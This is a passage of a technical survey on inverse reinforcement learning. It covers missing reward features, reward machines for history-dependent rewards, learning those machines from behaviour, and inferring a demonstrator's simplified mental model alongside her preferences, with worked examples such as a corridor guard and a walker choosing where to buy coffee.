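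They tried this with a robot arm that moves a cup from a shelf to a table. The arm's features were the efficiency of the motion, the distance to the table and the distance to a laptop. A simulated demonstration that kept the cup close to the table led to the right weights and the highest β, and a real person's less tidy version led to the right weights and a somewhat lower β. When the demonstration kept the cup away from the person's body, a distance that was not among the features, the robot's belief spread almost evenly over all the weights at the lowest values of β. The robot can then stop and ask, or disregard the demonstration.

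When a person pushes the arm while it is moving, the robot needs a faster estimate:

β̂ = k / (2λ(|u|² − |u\*|²)).

Here u is the push, u\* is the gentlest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount, k is the number of dimensions of the push, and λ is the model's weight on the person's effort. Suppose the robot's only feature is the distance to the table, and a person twists the arm to keep a mug upright. If the arm also sinks a little, a light push straight down would have changed that distance equally, so β̂ is low. A robot with a fixed β inferred that the person cared about the table, and its motion became erratic. The robot that estimated β mostly avoided this mistake, though it still didn't learn to keep the mug upright.

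Low β is ambiguous because the person may be clumsy or may have misjudged what the robot was doing. High β can also mislead. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that a robot may explain an input fairly well with the features it has even though the person wanted something else, and that this happens more often as the set of possible rewards grows. In an extreme case from the row of cells, the third policy in the table is exactly what a learner that valued the centre would do, so it would give no sign that anything was missing. The demonstrations that are safest in the worst case also conceal the mismatch best. *Aligning Robot Representations with Humans* (Bobu and Peng, 2022) lists both problems as open, along with the problem that a robot may have learned the right feature badly and so need more data on that feature rather than a new feature.

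### Teaching the missing feature

Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020), in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, proposed that once a robot has noticed the gap, it should ask the person to teach it the missing feature, rather than ask for more demonstrations and learn a reward directly from raw sensor data. The person gives a few "feature traces", each of which moves the arm from a state where the feature is strong to one where it is weak. To teach closeness to a laptop, she starts with the arm above the laptop and moves it away.

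Any two states on a trace form a comparison, because the earlier one should score higher. A trace of 39 states, the average length in their tests, yields 741 comparisons. A neural network g learns the feature from these, modeling the probability that s ranks above s′ as exp(g(s)) / (exp(g(s)) + exp(g(s′))). Further comparisons encourage all traces to share one starting value and one ending value. The robot then adds g to its features with a weight of zero and updates that weight using the push it could not explain before. The same team's *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) also lets a person teach several features in sequence before giving any demonstrations.

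In three tasks on a real arm, this method recovered the true reward more accurately than learning from demonstrations alone, whatever the amount of data. Twelve people then taught features to a simulated arm, and their features were much closer to an expert's than to an untrained network's. All of them had technical backgrounds, and the researchers told them which feature to teach, so the study doesn't show whether people can identify for themselves what a robot is missing. Bobu and colleagues also suggest that something as abstract as comfort may be hard to teach this way.

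The new feature also has to be a function of the robot's raw state, which in these experiments was mainly the positions of its joints and nearby objects. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, tested a case where this fails. The robot should avoid a laptop when it carries an open cup but not when it carries a closed one. The earlier method has no input for whether a cup is open, so it learned the same feature for both. Ngui and colleagues added such attributes by hand, and their graph-based networks made almost no error with the closed cup.

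They also found that moving the robot can leave the cause of a preference unclear even when the state is rich enough. When a cup stood next to the laptop, moving the arm away from one also moved it away from the other, and none of the networks learned from such traces that only the laptop mattered. When the person instead moved the laptop while the robot repeated the same motion, one of the new networks learned a feature close to the true one, although others marked too wide an area. The researchers made all the traces themselves and have not yet tested the method with users.

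### Features that both have but the teacher neglects

Sometimes the robot has the right feature but the teacher wasn't attending to it. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, give each feature its own β, so the probability of a demonstration depends on the products βᵢθᵢ. A product near zero may mean that the teacher doesn't care about feature i, or that she cares but was concentrating on something else. Their robot looks for features that vary a lot between demonstrations and uses a language model to filter out those that are probably irrelevant. It then names the remaining features and asks the teacher to attend to them in new demonstrations.

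In a study with 12 people and a real robot arm, the learned reward improved by 0.021 on a normalised scale when the robot named the neglected feature, but got worse by 0.018 when it asked only for more demonstrations. Much of the difference came from how the robot used the data. After naming a feature, it could assume that people were paying attention to that feature and weight their demonstrations accordingly. When the researchers applied the same weighting to every condition, the differences were no longer significant. Naming the feature didn't reduce people's workload, and only five of the twelve preferred it.

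The team's next paper, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), replaces the extra demonstrations with choices between two motions that differ in the neglected features. In simulation, this recovered the reward up to 30.8% better than a standard method when the robot could ask only a few questions. Both papers start from a list of candidate features, which a designer or a language model can supply, and the robot will never ask about a feature missing from that list.

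A list of names is also not enough if people mean different things by them. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) first learn a "grounding" for each value, a function that scores how well an option serves it, and then learn how heavily each person weights the values. They assume that people share roughly the same groundings and differ only in their weights. They acknowledge that this may not hold, since one person may take fairness to mean balanced give and take while another takes it to mean equal workloads.

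In their example, a city route scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, and a motorway scores −2.1 and −1.2. A traveller who gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability gets −5.6 from the city route and −5.4 from the motorway, so she takes the motorway. Suppose a second traveller has the same weights, but to him sustainability means protecting a wetland that the motorway crosses. He scores the city route −1.0 for sustainability and the motorway −3.0, so his totals are −4.6 and −7.2 and he takes the city route. A learner that uses the shared grounding can explain this only by giving sustainability less than 0.375 times the weight of efficiency, when he gives it 0.5. It would infer that he cares less about sustainability than the first traveller.

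## Rewards that depend on history the agent's state leaves out

A person can teach a robot a missing feature only if the robot can compute that feature from its current raw state. Sometimes that state lacks the information but the record of earlier states contains it. For example, a robot that logs only a person's position has no variable for whether she is carrying shopping, but it can infer this from a logged visit to the shop. If she cares about getting the shopping home, her reward is Markovian in her own model, which includes the shopping, but non-Markovian in the robot's model, where it depends on where she has been as well as where she is.

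### A guard in a corridor

A corridor has three cells, with a door at each end. A night guard checks the doors in turn. From either end she can only walk back to the middle, and from the middle she can go left or right. She gets a reward of 1 when she reaches the door she did not check last, and 0 otherwise. The state in her model consists of her cell and the last door she checked, but a robot watching her records only her cell.

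Over a night, half of her moves from the middle go left and half go right. Under the Boltzmann model, equal frequencies mean that both moves have the same Q\*. Both ends lead straight back to the middle, so they must also have the same reward. The robot concludes that she doesn't care which way she goes, and more nights of data make it more certain. Every policy is optimal under the reward it infers, including one that checks only the left door all night. Topper, Velasquez and Atia (2024), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards*, cite a study by Memarian and others in which IRL without memory did badly when the true reward depended on history, and often earned no reward.

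Adding one bit to the state to record the last door she checked is enough to recover the task. Let V be the value of standing in the middle, with γ = 0.9. Walking on to the other door is worth 1 + 0.81V and going back is worth 0.81V, so V = 1/(1 − 0.81), or about 5.3, and the two moves differ in value by 1. With β = 2, a guard who wants to alternate walks on with probability 0.88. Suppose she makes 20 moves from the middle and alternates every time. Under a reward on the cells alone, those moves have a probability of at most (1/2)²⁰, about one in a million. Under the reward with memory, the probability is 0.88²⁰, or about 0.08, roughly 80,000 times as high.

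The missing bit might be in her memory or in a light above each door that stays on until she checks the other one. The robot can treat both cases alike because the cells she has visited determine the bit. If a supervisor sometimes radioed her to say which door to check next, those cells would no longer determine the bit, so remembering them would not be enough. A navigation system has the same problem when a parent drives slowly because a baby is asleep in the car and the system never records the baby.

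### Reward machines

Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced reward machines in 2018 as a compact way to write down such rewards. A reward machine is a finite automaton that takes events as input and outputs rewards. It has a finite set of nodes U, one of which is the starting node, and two functions, δ_u and δ_r. If the machine is in node u and receives event e, it moves to node δ_u(u, e) and outputs the reward δ_r(u, e). A labelling function L assigns an event to each environment state. In the corridor, L maps the end cells to "left door" and "right door" and the middle cell to "nothing". The guard's machine needs two nodes.

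| Node | On "left door" | On "right door" | On "nothing" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left checked last | Stay, pay 0 | Move to the other node, pay 1 | Stay, pay 0 |
| Right checked last | Move to the other node, pay 1 | Stay, pay 0 | Stay, pay 0 |

Combining the machine with the environment gives a product MDP, whose states are pairs (s, u):

T′(s′, u′ | s, u, a) = T(s′ | s, a) if u′ = δ_u(u, L(s′)), and 0 otherwise

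R′(s, u, a, s′, u′) = δ_r(u, L(s′))

The reward is Markovian in the product, so ordinary planning and learning methods work there, but the state space is larger. The corridor's three cells and two nodes give six pairs, although the guard can only be in four of them.

Larger tasks need more nodes. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (Corazza, Gavran and Neider, 2025), an agent has to find equipment, dig up gold or platinum, and then take it to a market. A simple version of their machine gives a reward of 1 for gold and 1.1 for platinum. It uses five nodes because it has to track which metal the agent is carrying. Their method learns such machines from the rewards an agent receives, but an IRL method has to find the machine without those rewards.

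### Tasks that no Markovian reward expresses

The guard's task is one of many that a reward on the agent's states cannot express. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) imagined a designer, Alice, who uses a reward function to convey a task to a learning agent, Bob. Alice might define the task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of trajectories. For each kind of definition, they proved that no Markovian reward works for certain tasks in certain environments.

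In one example there are two states and two actions, and Alice accepts only the two policies that choose a different action in each state. If both policies are optimal, then each action must be optimal in each state. But then an agent that takes the same action in both states is also optimal, which Alice wanted to rule out. Another example is the task "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the state is only the agent's position. If the state also included the last direction, Alice could reward the agent for repeating it.

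Abel and colleagues also gave an efficient test for whether a suitable reward exists. Given a set of acceptable policies, the test computes how often each policy visits each state, then uses linear programming to look for a reward that makes the acceptable policies equally good and better than every policy that differs from one of them in a single action. They ran the test on randomly chosen tasks in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some tasks had no suitable reward, and such tasks became more common as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them, even if the environments share the same states and actions.

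These results depend on the choice of states. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) points out that Abel and colleagues define Alice's preferences on the environment's state space and require the reward to be Markovian on that same space. It also discusses one of their counterexamples, in which two policies differ only in a state that neither reaches, so no reward can rank one above the other. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) keeps the same states but allows several rewards, and shows that for any set of deterministic policies, some combination of rewards characterises it.

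The limits also depend on what counts as expressing a task. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, note that any deterministic policy that depends only on the current state is optimal under some Markovian reward. The guard's policy doesn't meet this condition when the state is only her cell. Skalse and Abate require the reward to rank all policies correctly, because a learning algorithm in a complex environment may never find the best one. By this standard, a Markovian reward can combine several objectives only as a weighted sum. Except in degenerate cases, it cannot express a goal such as "make the worst-served objective as good as possible".

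It also cannot express most attitudes to risk. Suppose someone values a total at its square root. She then prefers a certain total of 5, worth 2.24 to her, to an even chance of 11 or nothing, worth 1.66, although the gamble has the higher expected total. Memory can fix this too if there is no discounting. If the agent remembers its running total, its reward at each step can be the increase in the total's square root, and these increases add up to the square root of the final total. But a running total can take infinitely many values, so a machine with finitely many nodes may not be able to store it.

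Skalse and Abate's last class of tasks is harder to fix this way. An instruction such as "always be able to return to the start" is about what the agent could have done, and a record of what it did isn't enough to determine that.

### Recovering the memory from behaviour

If a person's reward does come from a reward machine, an observer may be able to reconstruct the machine from her behaviour. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025) describes a method for doing this without access to the rewards or the nodes. Its main example is a robot that patrols four rooms, A, B, C and D, in that order. Each room has four cells, and together the rooms form a four-by-four grid. The robot sometimes slips into a neighbouring cell. Its reward machine has four nodes, which track its progress through the patrol. If the robot passes through three cells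 of A, one of B and one of C, the machine reads AAABC and moves to the next node at the first A, at B and at C.

The demonstrator maximises reward plus a bonus for acting randomly, so every action has some chance of being chosen and every possible sequence of events eventually occurs. The learner knows the environment's dynamics, the label of each cell, and the probability of each action in each cell after each sequence of events up to a maximum length. Shehab and colleagues call these action probabilities a prefix tree policy.

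The demonstrator's choices depend only on the cell and the node. So if she acts differently in the same cell after two different histories, those histories must have led to different nodes. In the corridor, the guard goes right from the middle after "left door, nothing" and left after "left door, nothing, right door, nothing", so the machine must be in a different node each time. But she may act the same way in two different nodes, so the same action doesn't show that the node is the same.

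The method turns these observations into a logic puzzle for a SAT solver, a program that searches for true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions. For each pair of nodes i and j and each event k, a variable records whether event k takes the machine from i to j. The conditions require that:

- each event takes each node to exactly one node;
- two histories that lead to different behaviour end in different nodes;
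- an event that has just moved the machine into a node does not move it out again if it repeats (an optional condition, for tasks where it doesn't matter how long each stage lasts).

The search starts with one node and adds more until a solution exists. The guard needs two nodes. The patrol task needs four, which gives 64 variables and about 4.3 billion possible machines before the conditions on behaviour rule any out. Once the solver has found the transitions, an ordinary IRL method finds the rewards on the product MDP, under the constraint that they depend only on the node and the event.

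The learner has access only to finite histories, and a longer one might reveal a difference between the true machine and the learned one that shorter ones missed. Shehab and colleagues proved that histories of length |S| × u_max² are always long enough to reveal any difference, where u_max is an upper limit on the number of nodes. If both machines run on the same history, the environment's state and the two machines' nodes can form at most |S| × u_max² combinations, so a longer history must repeat one of them. Cutting out the loop between the repeats leaves a shorter history that ends in the same combination, so any disagreement between the machines also appears in a history within the limit. For the patrol task this length is 256, but histories of six events were enough in practice.

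| Task | States | Longest history used | Pairs of histories with different behaviour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol four rooms | 16 | 6 | 7,264 | True machine |
| Patrol with a hallway between rooms | 9 | 9 | 241,435 | True machine |
| Stack blocks in three arrangements, in order | 60 | 9 | 31,656 | True machine |
| Stack blocks in two arrangements, avoiding another | 60 | 8 | 24,763 | Over 1,000 machines with four nodes |

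"True machine" means one with the true transitions, though the nodes may be named differently. The solver took under three seconds on each of these tasks. Without the optional condition, the patrol task produced 168,341 pairs and took seven seconds, with the same result. The hallway required longer histories because the robot has to cross it between rooms, so the shortest route to the last node is "A, hallway, B, hallway, C" instead of "A, B, C".

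The last row of the table shows a limit of the guarantee. A robot that stacks the blocks correctly receives a reward of 1 forever. If it passes through the forbidden arrangement, it gets 0.2 once and then nothing. In both cases its later actions don't affect its reward, so it acts at random, and the learner cannot use those actions to distinguish success from failure. When Shehab and colleagues allowed only three nodes, the method found a smaller machine that fits the behaviour equally well. They call two machines policy-equivalent if they lead to the same behaviour in a given labelled environment, and the method recovers the true machine only up to this equivalence. A policy-equivalent machine is good enough for a robot working in the same environment. It could fail in a new one where the robot can still act usefully after a mistake, because success and failure would then require different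 behaviour.

The method also needs exact action probabilities. In a finite set of demonstrations, two histories that lead to the same node will show slightly different action frequencies by chance, so a strict test would treat them as different nodes. The journal version, *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (2025), deals with estimated policies and adds examples with a robot arm and data from mouse experiments.

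### Learning from noisy experts and from scores

Topper and colleagues allow for noise from the start. Their method extends Bayesian IRL, so it assigns each candidate machine a probability instead of accepting or rejecting it. For each candidate, the learner builds the product MDP, works out which node the expert would have been in at each step, and applies the Boltzmann formula to the action she took. The prior favours simple machines. Under it, each transition stays in the same node with probability 3/5 and gives zero reward with probability 3/4.

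The learner then uses simulated annealing to search for the most probable machine. It repeatedly changes a few random entries in the current machine and keeps the new version if it scores better. Early in the search, it also keeps many worse versions to avoid getting stuck. The researchers ruled out by hand a machine that never gives a reward, because it explains nothing.

They tested the method on three grid worlds and kept the best-scoring machine from three runs on each.

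| Task | Demonstrations | Expert's average reward | Learner's average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a charger, drying off first if wet | 1,000 episodes of 25 steps | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Bring coffee to an office without hitting decorations | 100 episodes of 100 steps | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| The same, with weak coffee worth 1 and strong coffee worth 2 | 300 episodes of 100 steps | 1.37 | 2.0 |

The learner can beat the expert because the expert makes mistakes, while the learner optimises the reward it has inferred. These scores show that the inferred machines were useful in the grids where the expert had acted, but not that they were the true ones. The method also returns only one machine, so users can't tell how many others fit equally well, as they could from a SAT solver's list of every solution. Users must also specify the number of nodes and the possible reward values in advance.

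An older approach needs no list of events. In *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022) assume that an evaluator watches a whole trajectory and scores it. The score is a sum of rewards R(s, a, h), where h is a hidden state that changes with each step the evaluator sees. They trained a recurrent neural network, which carries a memory from one step to the next, to predict the scores. The network has to learn both the reward and how h changes.

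In one of their five tasks, an agent has to pick up a key before a treasure is worth anything, but the recorded state contains only the agent's position. A network without memory predicted the scores with a mean squared error of 7.76, compared with 0.39 for the version with memory that did best overall. Agents trained with the learned rewards and hidden states came close to those trained with the true ones, and did better in two tasks. In the simpler tasks, the researchers also swapped scores between trajectories at random. On nearly every measure, they had to swap at least 30% of the scores before the network with memory did as badly as the memoryless one with correct scores.

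Programs produced all the scores, and numerical scores carry more information than rankings, which people usually find easier to give. The researchers also knew that two numbers were enough to represent the hidden state in each task, and built the networks accordingly. They point out that h could be something in the environment that only the evaluator sees or something in the evaluator's mind, such as mood, and that the mathematics is the same. Either way, the recorded states and actions have to determine h, as they do for the guard's last door.

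### Who supplies the events

Shehab and colleagues' 2025 method and Topper and colleagues' method are both given the labelling function. Corazza and colleagues describe labels as knowledge that the user provides, and the learner relies heavily on it. In the corridor, the labels mark the doors as relevant and distinguish one from the other. Suppose L gave both doors the same label, "door", and the guard started some nights at the left end and others at the right. The history "door, nothing" would then precede moves in both directions equally often, and the learner would again infer indifference. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) states the general condition that the labels must preserve enough of the history to determine the reward.

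Mistakes in the labels can also persist in the machine's memory. If a sensor misses the guard's visit to the right door, the machine gives no reward for it and stays in "left checked last". When she next reaches the left door, the machine counts this as a repeat visit and again gives no reward, so she misses two rewards because of one missed event. *RM-VLM* (2026), which uses a vision-language model to label camera images, reduces the effect of such mistakes by keeping a probability for each node.

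Several methods learn the labels but need other information instead. In *Neural Reward Machines*, Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco (2024) train a network to label images while the agent learns the task. Their learner knows the machine and observes the rewards, but more than one labelling may still fit. In their example, the agent has to visit a pickaxe, some lava and a door in any order. Swapping the labels "pickaxe" and "lava" changes none of the rewards, so the learner cannot tell from the rewards which is which. *DeepDFA* (2026) also learns the labels for a task whose automaton is known. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026) replaces labels with formulas over the agent's raw observations, and its agent also receives rewards.

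In *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026) learn the labels and the reward machine together from behaviour alone. Histories here are sequences of cells, and extra variables in the SAT problem record each cell's label. On the patrol task, with four labels to assign, the solver found 36 solutions. All of them grouped the cells into the correct rooms and had the correct machine, and they differed only in the names of the labels and nodes.

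This takes far more data, because there are many more sequences of cells than of events. With histories of up to nine cells, the patrol task produced 414 million pairs, taking up about 25 gigabytes. The researchers reduced this by having the learner select which histories to query. It looks for pairs that about half of the remaining candidate machines send to the same node and the other half to different nodes, so an informative answer can eliminate about half of them. This version needed 292,000 pairs and half the computing time.

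The learner still needs the demonstrator's exact policy for the histories it asks about, and each label must still be a function of the robot's states. Suppose the guard's next move depends on whether she found the door locked, but the robot records only her cell. Every labelling function then gives the same label whether the door was locked or not, and the robot can't tell which from her past cells.

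## A demonstrator who plans with a simplified map

The robot that watched the night guard had a poorer model of her task than she did. In other cases the robot's model is accurate and the person plans with a simpler one. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of Alice, who walks through a city to get coffee. She would much rather go to a bakery than to a fast-food restaurant, but the bakery is in a closed courtyard that can only be reached through an unlocked building. Alice doesn't realise the building is unlocked, so she buys fast-food coffee. A standard IRL learner whose model includes the unlocked building infers that she prefers fast food.

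Allowing for noisy choices doesn't help much. Under the Boltzmann model, one trip to the fast-food restaurant could be a mistake, but Alice goes there every morning, and repeating the same mistake that often is very unlikely.

### Planning with part of the map

Rane and colleagues call the simplified version of a task in which a person plans a construal. They take the idea from Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, who describe a task as a collection of causes and effects. In a living room, pulling the coffee table moves it, and walking into the couch stops you. Each effect i assigns a probability eᵢ(s′ | s, a) to each next state, and a construal c is a subset of the effects. The person plans with the dynamics

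T_c(s′ | s, a) ∝ Π eᵢ(s′ | s, a), with the product running over the effects in c.

Someone who includes the table but leaves out the couch will plan to pull the table and then back into the couch. Ho and colleagues therefore score a construal by how well its plan works in the real room:

VOR(c) = U(π_c) − |c|.

VOR stands for "value of representation". U(π_c) is the value the plan actually achieves, and |c| is the number of effects the person has to keep in mind. In value-guided construal, people choose construals that have a high VOR.

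Suppose the bakery is worth 10 to Alice, fast food is worth 6, and thinking about the unlocked building subtracts 1. Including the building gives 10 − 1 = 9, so she should include it. If the bakery were worth only 6.5, including the building would give 5.5, and she would do better to ignore it and get fast food. Alice strongly prefers the bakery, so leaving the building out of her construal is a mistake by this standard. The theory doesn't rule out such mistakes, because a person would need to know about the building to work out that it is worth thinking about. Ho and colleagues leave open how people find good construals.

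Ho and colleagues tested the theory with mazes. In the first experiment, 161 people each moved a dot through twelve mazes, each with seven obstacles, then rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. People reported more awareness of the obstacles that a value-guided planner would include in its simplified map. In another experiment, 78 people had to remember which of two obstacles had been in the maze they had just finished. Some obstacles mattered for planning but were far from the best route, so people could not have noticed them simply by passing close by. Ho and colleagues fitted a statistical model with value-guided construal and ten other predictors of memory, and removing value-guided construal worsened the fit more than removing any other predictor.

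In this theory, a construal keeps the real task's states, actions and utilities and changes only the dynamics. Alice and the learner agree that there is a building and a bakery, but disagree about what happens if she tries the door.

### Inferring the reward and the construal together

Bayesian IRL assumes that the person plans with the true dynamics T. After a sequence ζ of states and actions, the learner's belief about the reward R is

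P(R | ζ) ∝ P(R) Π π(aₜ | sₜ; R, T).

Here π gives the probability that a noisy planner with that reward and those dynamics takes each observed action. Rane and colleagues replace T with the person's construed dynamics T̃, which the learner also has to infer:

P(R, T̃ | ζ) ∝ P(R, T̃) Π π(aₜ | sₜ; R, T̃).

Suppose Alice does what seems best to her with probability 0.95. The learner starts with independent even odds on whether she prefers the bakery and whether she knows that the building is unlocked. The table gives the probability that each learner then assigns to Alice preferring the bakery.

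| What the learner has seen | Infers reward only | Infers reward and construal |
|---|---|---|
| One trip to fast food, with the bakery in the courtyard | 0.05 | 0.34 |
| Two such trips | 0.003 | 0.33 |
| Two such trips, and one to a bakery that opens onto the street | 0.05 | 0.90 |

The joint learner never becomes certain of Alice's preference from the courtyard trips alone. Three of its four hypotheses predict those trips equally well, and Alice prefers the bakery in one of the three, so the probability that she prefers it levels off at one third. The trip to the street bakery reveals her preference because her belief about the unlocked building doesn't affect that trip. The reward-only learner has to treat the same trip as a mistake because the courtyard trips outnumber it two to one.

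These results also depend on the prior P(R, T̃). If Alice chooses construals by their value, her preferences affect what she notices. Suppose people who prefer the bakery have an 80% chance of discovering the way in. After one trip to fast food, the probability that Alice prefers the bakery then drops to 0.19 instead of 0.34, because someone who preferred it would probably have found the door.

### How much a wrong map can cost

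To show how serious the problem can be, Rane and colleagues use a bound from Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*. They compare a learner that takes the construal into account with one that assumes the true dynamics. On the real task, the values of the two learners' policies differ by at most

γ · R_max / (1 − γ)² · max ‖T(· | s, a) − T̃(· | s, a)‖₁.

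R_max is the largest absolute reward. The last factor is the mismatch between the two sets of dynamics. It is the sum of the absolute differences in next-state probabilities, taken at the state and action where that sum is largest, and it can range from 0 to 2.

With γ = 0.9, a maximum reward of 1 and a mismatch of 0.1, the bound is 0.9 × 1 / 0.01 × 0.1 = 9. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, their discounted sum is at most 10, so the bound permits the loss of nearly everything. Yet a mismatch of 0.1 is a small error, which could come from believing that a door opens 95% of the time when it always opens. Alice believes that the door never opens when it always does, which is a mismatch of 2 and raises the bound to 180. No policy can lose more than 10, so the bound is uninformative in her case.

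Viano and colleagues show that their bound is tight, meaning it can't be improved in general. But it is only an upper limit, so a learner in a particular city may lose nothing. The bound also comes from a slightly different problem, in which the expert actually acts in a world with different dynamics, such as one where her car has different brakes. This difference doesn't matter for Alice, who never tries the door and so takes the same route in either world, but it does for a driver who misjudges her own brakes, because she ends up in places she didn't plan to visit.

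### Walkers who overlook shortcuts

Rane and colleagues therefore also ran simulations on three grids. Each grid had a pink goal, a yellow goal, and several three-by-three blocks. The blocks were solid, except that some had "notches", lighter blue squares that a walker could pass through. The simulations included four walkers, one for each combination of preferred goal and construal. Two walkers used the notches, and two treated every block as entirely solid.

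When the walkers used the notches, both learners inferred their preferences equally well. The difficult case was the walker who preferred pink but ignored the notches. She could reach the pink goal in only one of the three grids and went to yellow in the other two. The reward-only learner confidently inferred that she preferred yellow, while the joint learner correctly inferred pink. The evidence has the same form as in the last row of the table about Alice, and again only the layout with an open route made it possible to distinguish the preference from the construal.

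The researchers showed the same paths to 100 people. For each walker, participants watched a replay in all three grids and answered two true-or-false questions about whether the walker knew they could walk through notches and whether they preferred the pink goal. In the difficult case, 70% got the preference right, compared with 98% or 99% for the other three walkers. The peer-reviewed version of *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Ho and colleagues, 2024) adds a test that compares the two walkers who ignored notches. Significantly more people said "pink" for the walker who preferred it than for the other, although both walkers went to yellow in most grids.

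This is good evidence that people can reason about someone else's construal, but weaker evidence that they do so unprompted. The instructions told participants that notches can be hard to see, that walkers might not be paying attention to them, and that each walker would always choose the preferred goal if it seemed accessible, so participants started with most of the joint model. People's answers had a reported correlation of 0.97 with the joint learner's and 0.76 with the reward-only learner's, but each correlation comes from only four data points, one per walker. The 70% result is more informative, since a reward-only account predicts that most people would get this case wrong.

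The joint learner had an easy task too, because it had to consider only two construals, one of them correct. Rane and colleagues acknowledge that real settings have countless more features a person might overlook, and that a hard-coded list like theirs would not be enough.

### Learning what someone believes before learning what they want

Reddy and colleagues' method first estimates a user's beliefs about dynamics. The learner can then hold those beliefs fixed while it infers the reward in a new task, so it doesn't have to infer both jointly. For Alice, this would mean first sending her on errands with known destinations and seeing which buildings she walks around.

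One errand would not be enough to infer Alice's map. Reddy and colleagues point out that a learner that sees only one task can explain any action by supposing that the user expected it to lead straight to the goal. Several tasks rule this out, because the same beliefs must explain actions aimed at different goals. They also tried a prior under which the user may be wrong about which action has which effect, but expects only effects that some available action could actually have. This prior fits Alice if standing still is one of her actions, since she expects the same result from trying the door. It helped when the user's beliefs were close to the truth.

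In a simulated grid world, standard IRL failed to learn the rewards of a user with false beliefs, but it succeeded when given the beliefs estimated by Reddy and colleagues' method. Learning rewards and beliefs at the same time worked better than chance but much worse than estimating the beliefs first. With human players of Lunar Lander, their method estimated a slower version of the game, which fits the players' habit of acting as if gravity were weaker than it was. Help based on this estimate led to more landings and fewer crashes. However, the players' true beliefs are unknown, and the researchers tested reward learning only on simulated users.

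The two-stage method assumes that beliefs stay the same from one task to the next. This is reasonable for a player's sense of gravity, but less so for a construal, which Ho and colleagues expect to change with the goal. Alice might ignore a side door on her way to the post office but look for one when she wants a pastry.

People can also be wrong about particular facts. In a post on the AI Alignment Forum, Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who walks to a café that has already closed. A learner that assumes she knew it was closed will infer that she wanted a walk. Another person takes a drug that is widely known not to work. He may believe it works, have picked up the wrong pill, or want its side effects, and each explanation implies a different preference.

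Steinhardt and Evans also explain why a learner may not notice such a mistake. Suppose someone does a boring task for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which she enjoys boring tasks predicts her behaviour correctly 99% of the time. A model with the right goal could predict less accurately if it is slightly wrong about how she pursues that goal. Choosing the model that predicts best can therefore mean choosing the wrong reward.

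In one simulation, a person had nine days to finish a tedious paper and put it off until the last day. After six days, a learner that allowed only for random noise was very confident that she didn't care about the paper. A learner that also allowed for procrastination never became confident of this. As with Alice, the learner avoided a false conclusion because its hypotheses included the right explanation, which someone had to think of beforehand.

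### Whether behaviour can separate reward from construal

The main objection to joint inference is that a learner can often explain the same behaviour by changing either the reward or the construal. If the learner allows every possible construal, it can't learn anything about the reward from behaviour. For any reward that depends only on states, the learner can suppose Alice believes that the actions she takes lead to the best state and all others lead to the worst. Her behaviour would then be optimal for that reward, so the learner can't rule it out.

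Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that any policy that gives every action some probability is Boltzmann-rational for some reward. A learner that assumes the demonstrator plans with the true dynamics can therefore explain such a policy even if the demonstrator used false ones, provided the learner can choose any reward. Favouring simple explanations doesn't solve this in general. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved that a learner cannot recover both a person's reward and a model of how they act from a single set of behaviour if it relies only on the joint simplicity of the two.

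In practice, learners consider a limited range of rewards, which may not include one that reproduces the effect of a construal. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, tested this on a small driving grid. The driver earns 100 for reaching the goal, loses 10 for hitting a traffic cone and loses 100 for hitting a parked car. Driving on ice carries no penalty, but the car slips sideways with probability 0.4. They simulated 100 drives by a driver who tended to ignore ice, then fitted an IRL model that was given the true reward but could add bonuses for driving on ice and adjust the driver's noise and discount factor.

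The simulated driver visited two ice patches about equally often. The fitted IRL driver visited the first and mostly avoided the second, and it sometimes failed to reach the goal. A model of the driver's attention fitted the data much better. A more flexible reward might have narrowed the gap, but the result shows that behaviour can contain evidence about attention that a plausible set of rewards doesn't account for.

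Banerjee and colleagues also redefine a construal as a set of objects, and the driver plans as if any object outside the set were not there. A driver who leaves out a traffic cone therefore ignores the penalty for hitting it as well as its position. Situations that differ only in the objects she ignores look the same to her, so her construal is a coarse model of the road. This means the reward she plans with can differ from the reward she receives, whereas in Ho and colleagues' version only the dynamics could differ.

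With the reward known, Banerjee and colleagues could estimate what a driver tends to ignore. They simulated 1,000 drivers with different biases and recovered the biases about ice and cones well, but the bias about parked cars less well. Hitting a parked car carries such a large penalty that even drivers who tend to ignore parked cars usually attend to them, so the bias rarely shows. In a more realistic simulator built on recorded traffic, 80 drives, or about 12 minutes of driving, were enough to estimate three other biases. All the drivers whose biases they estimated were simulated, and they leave inferring rewards and biases together for future work.

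### How much error inverse reinforcement learning tolerates

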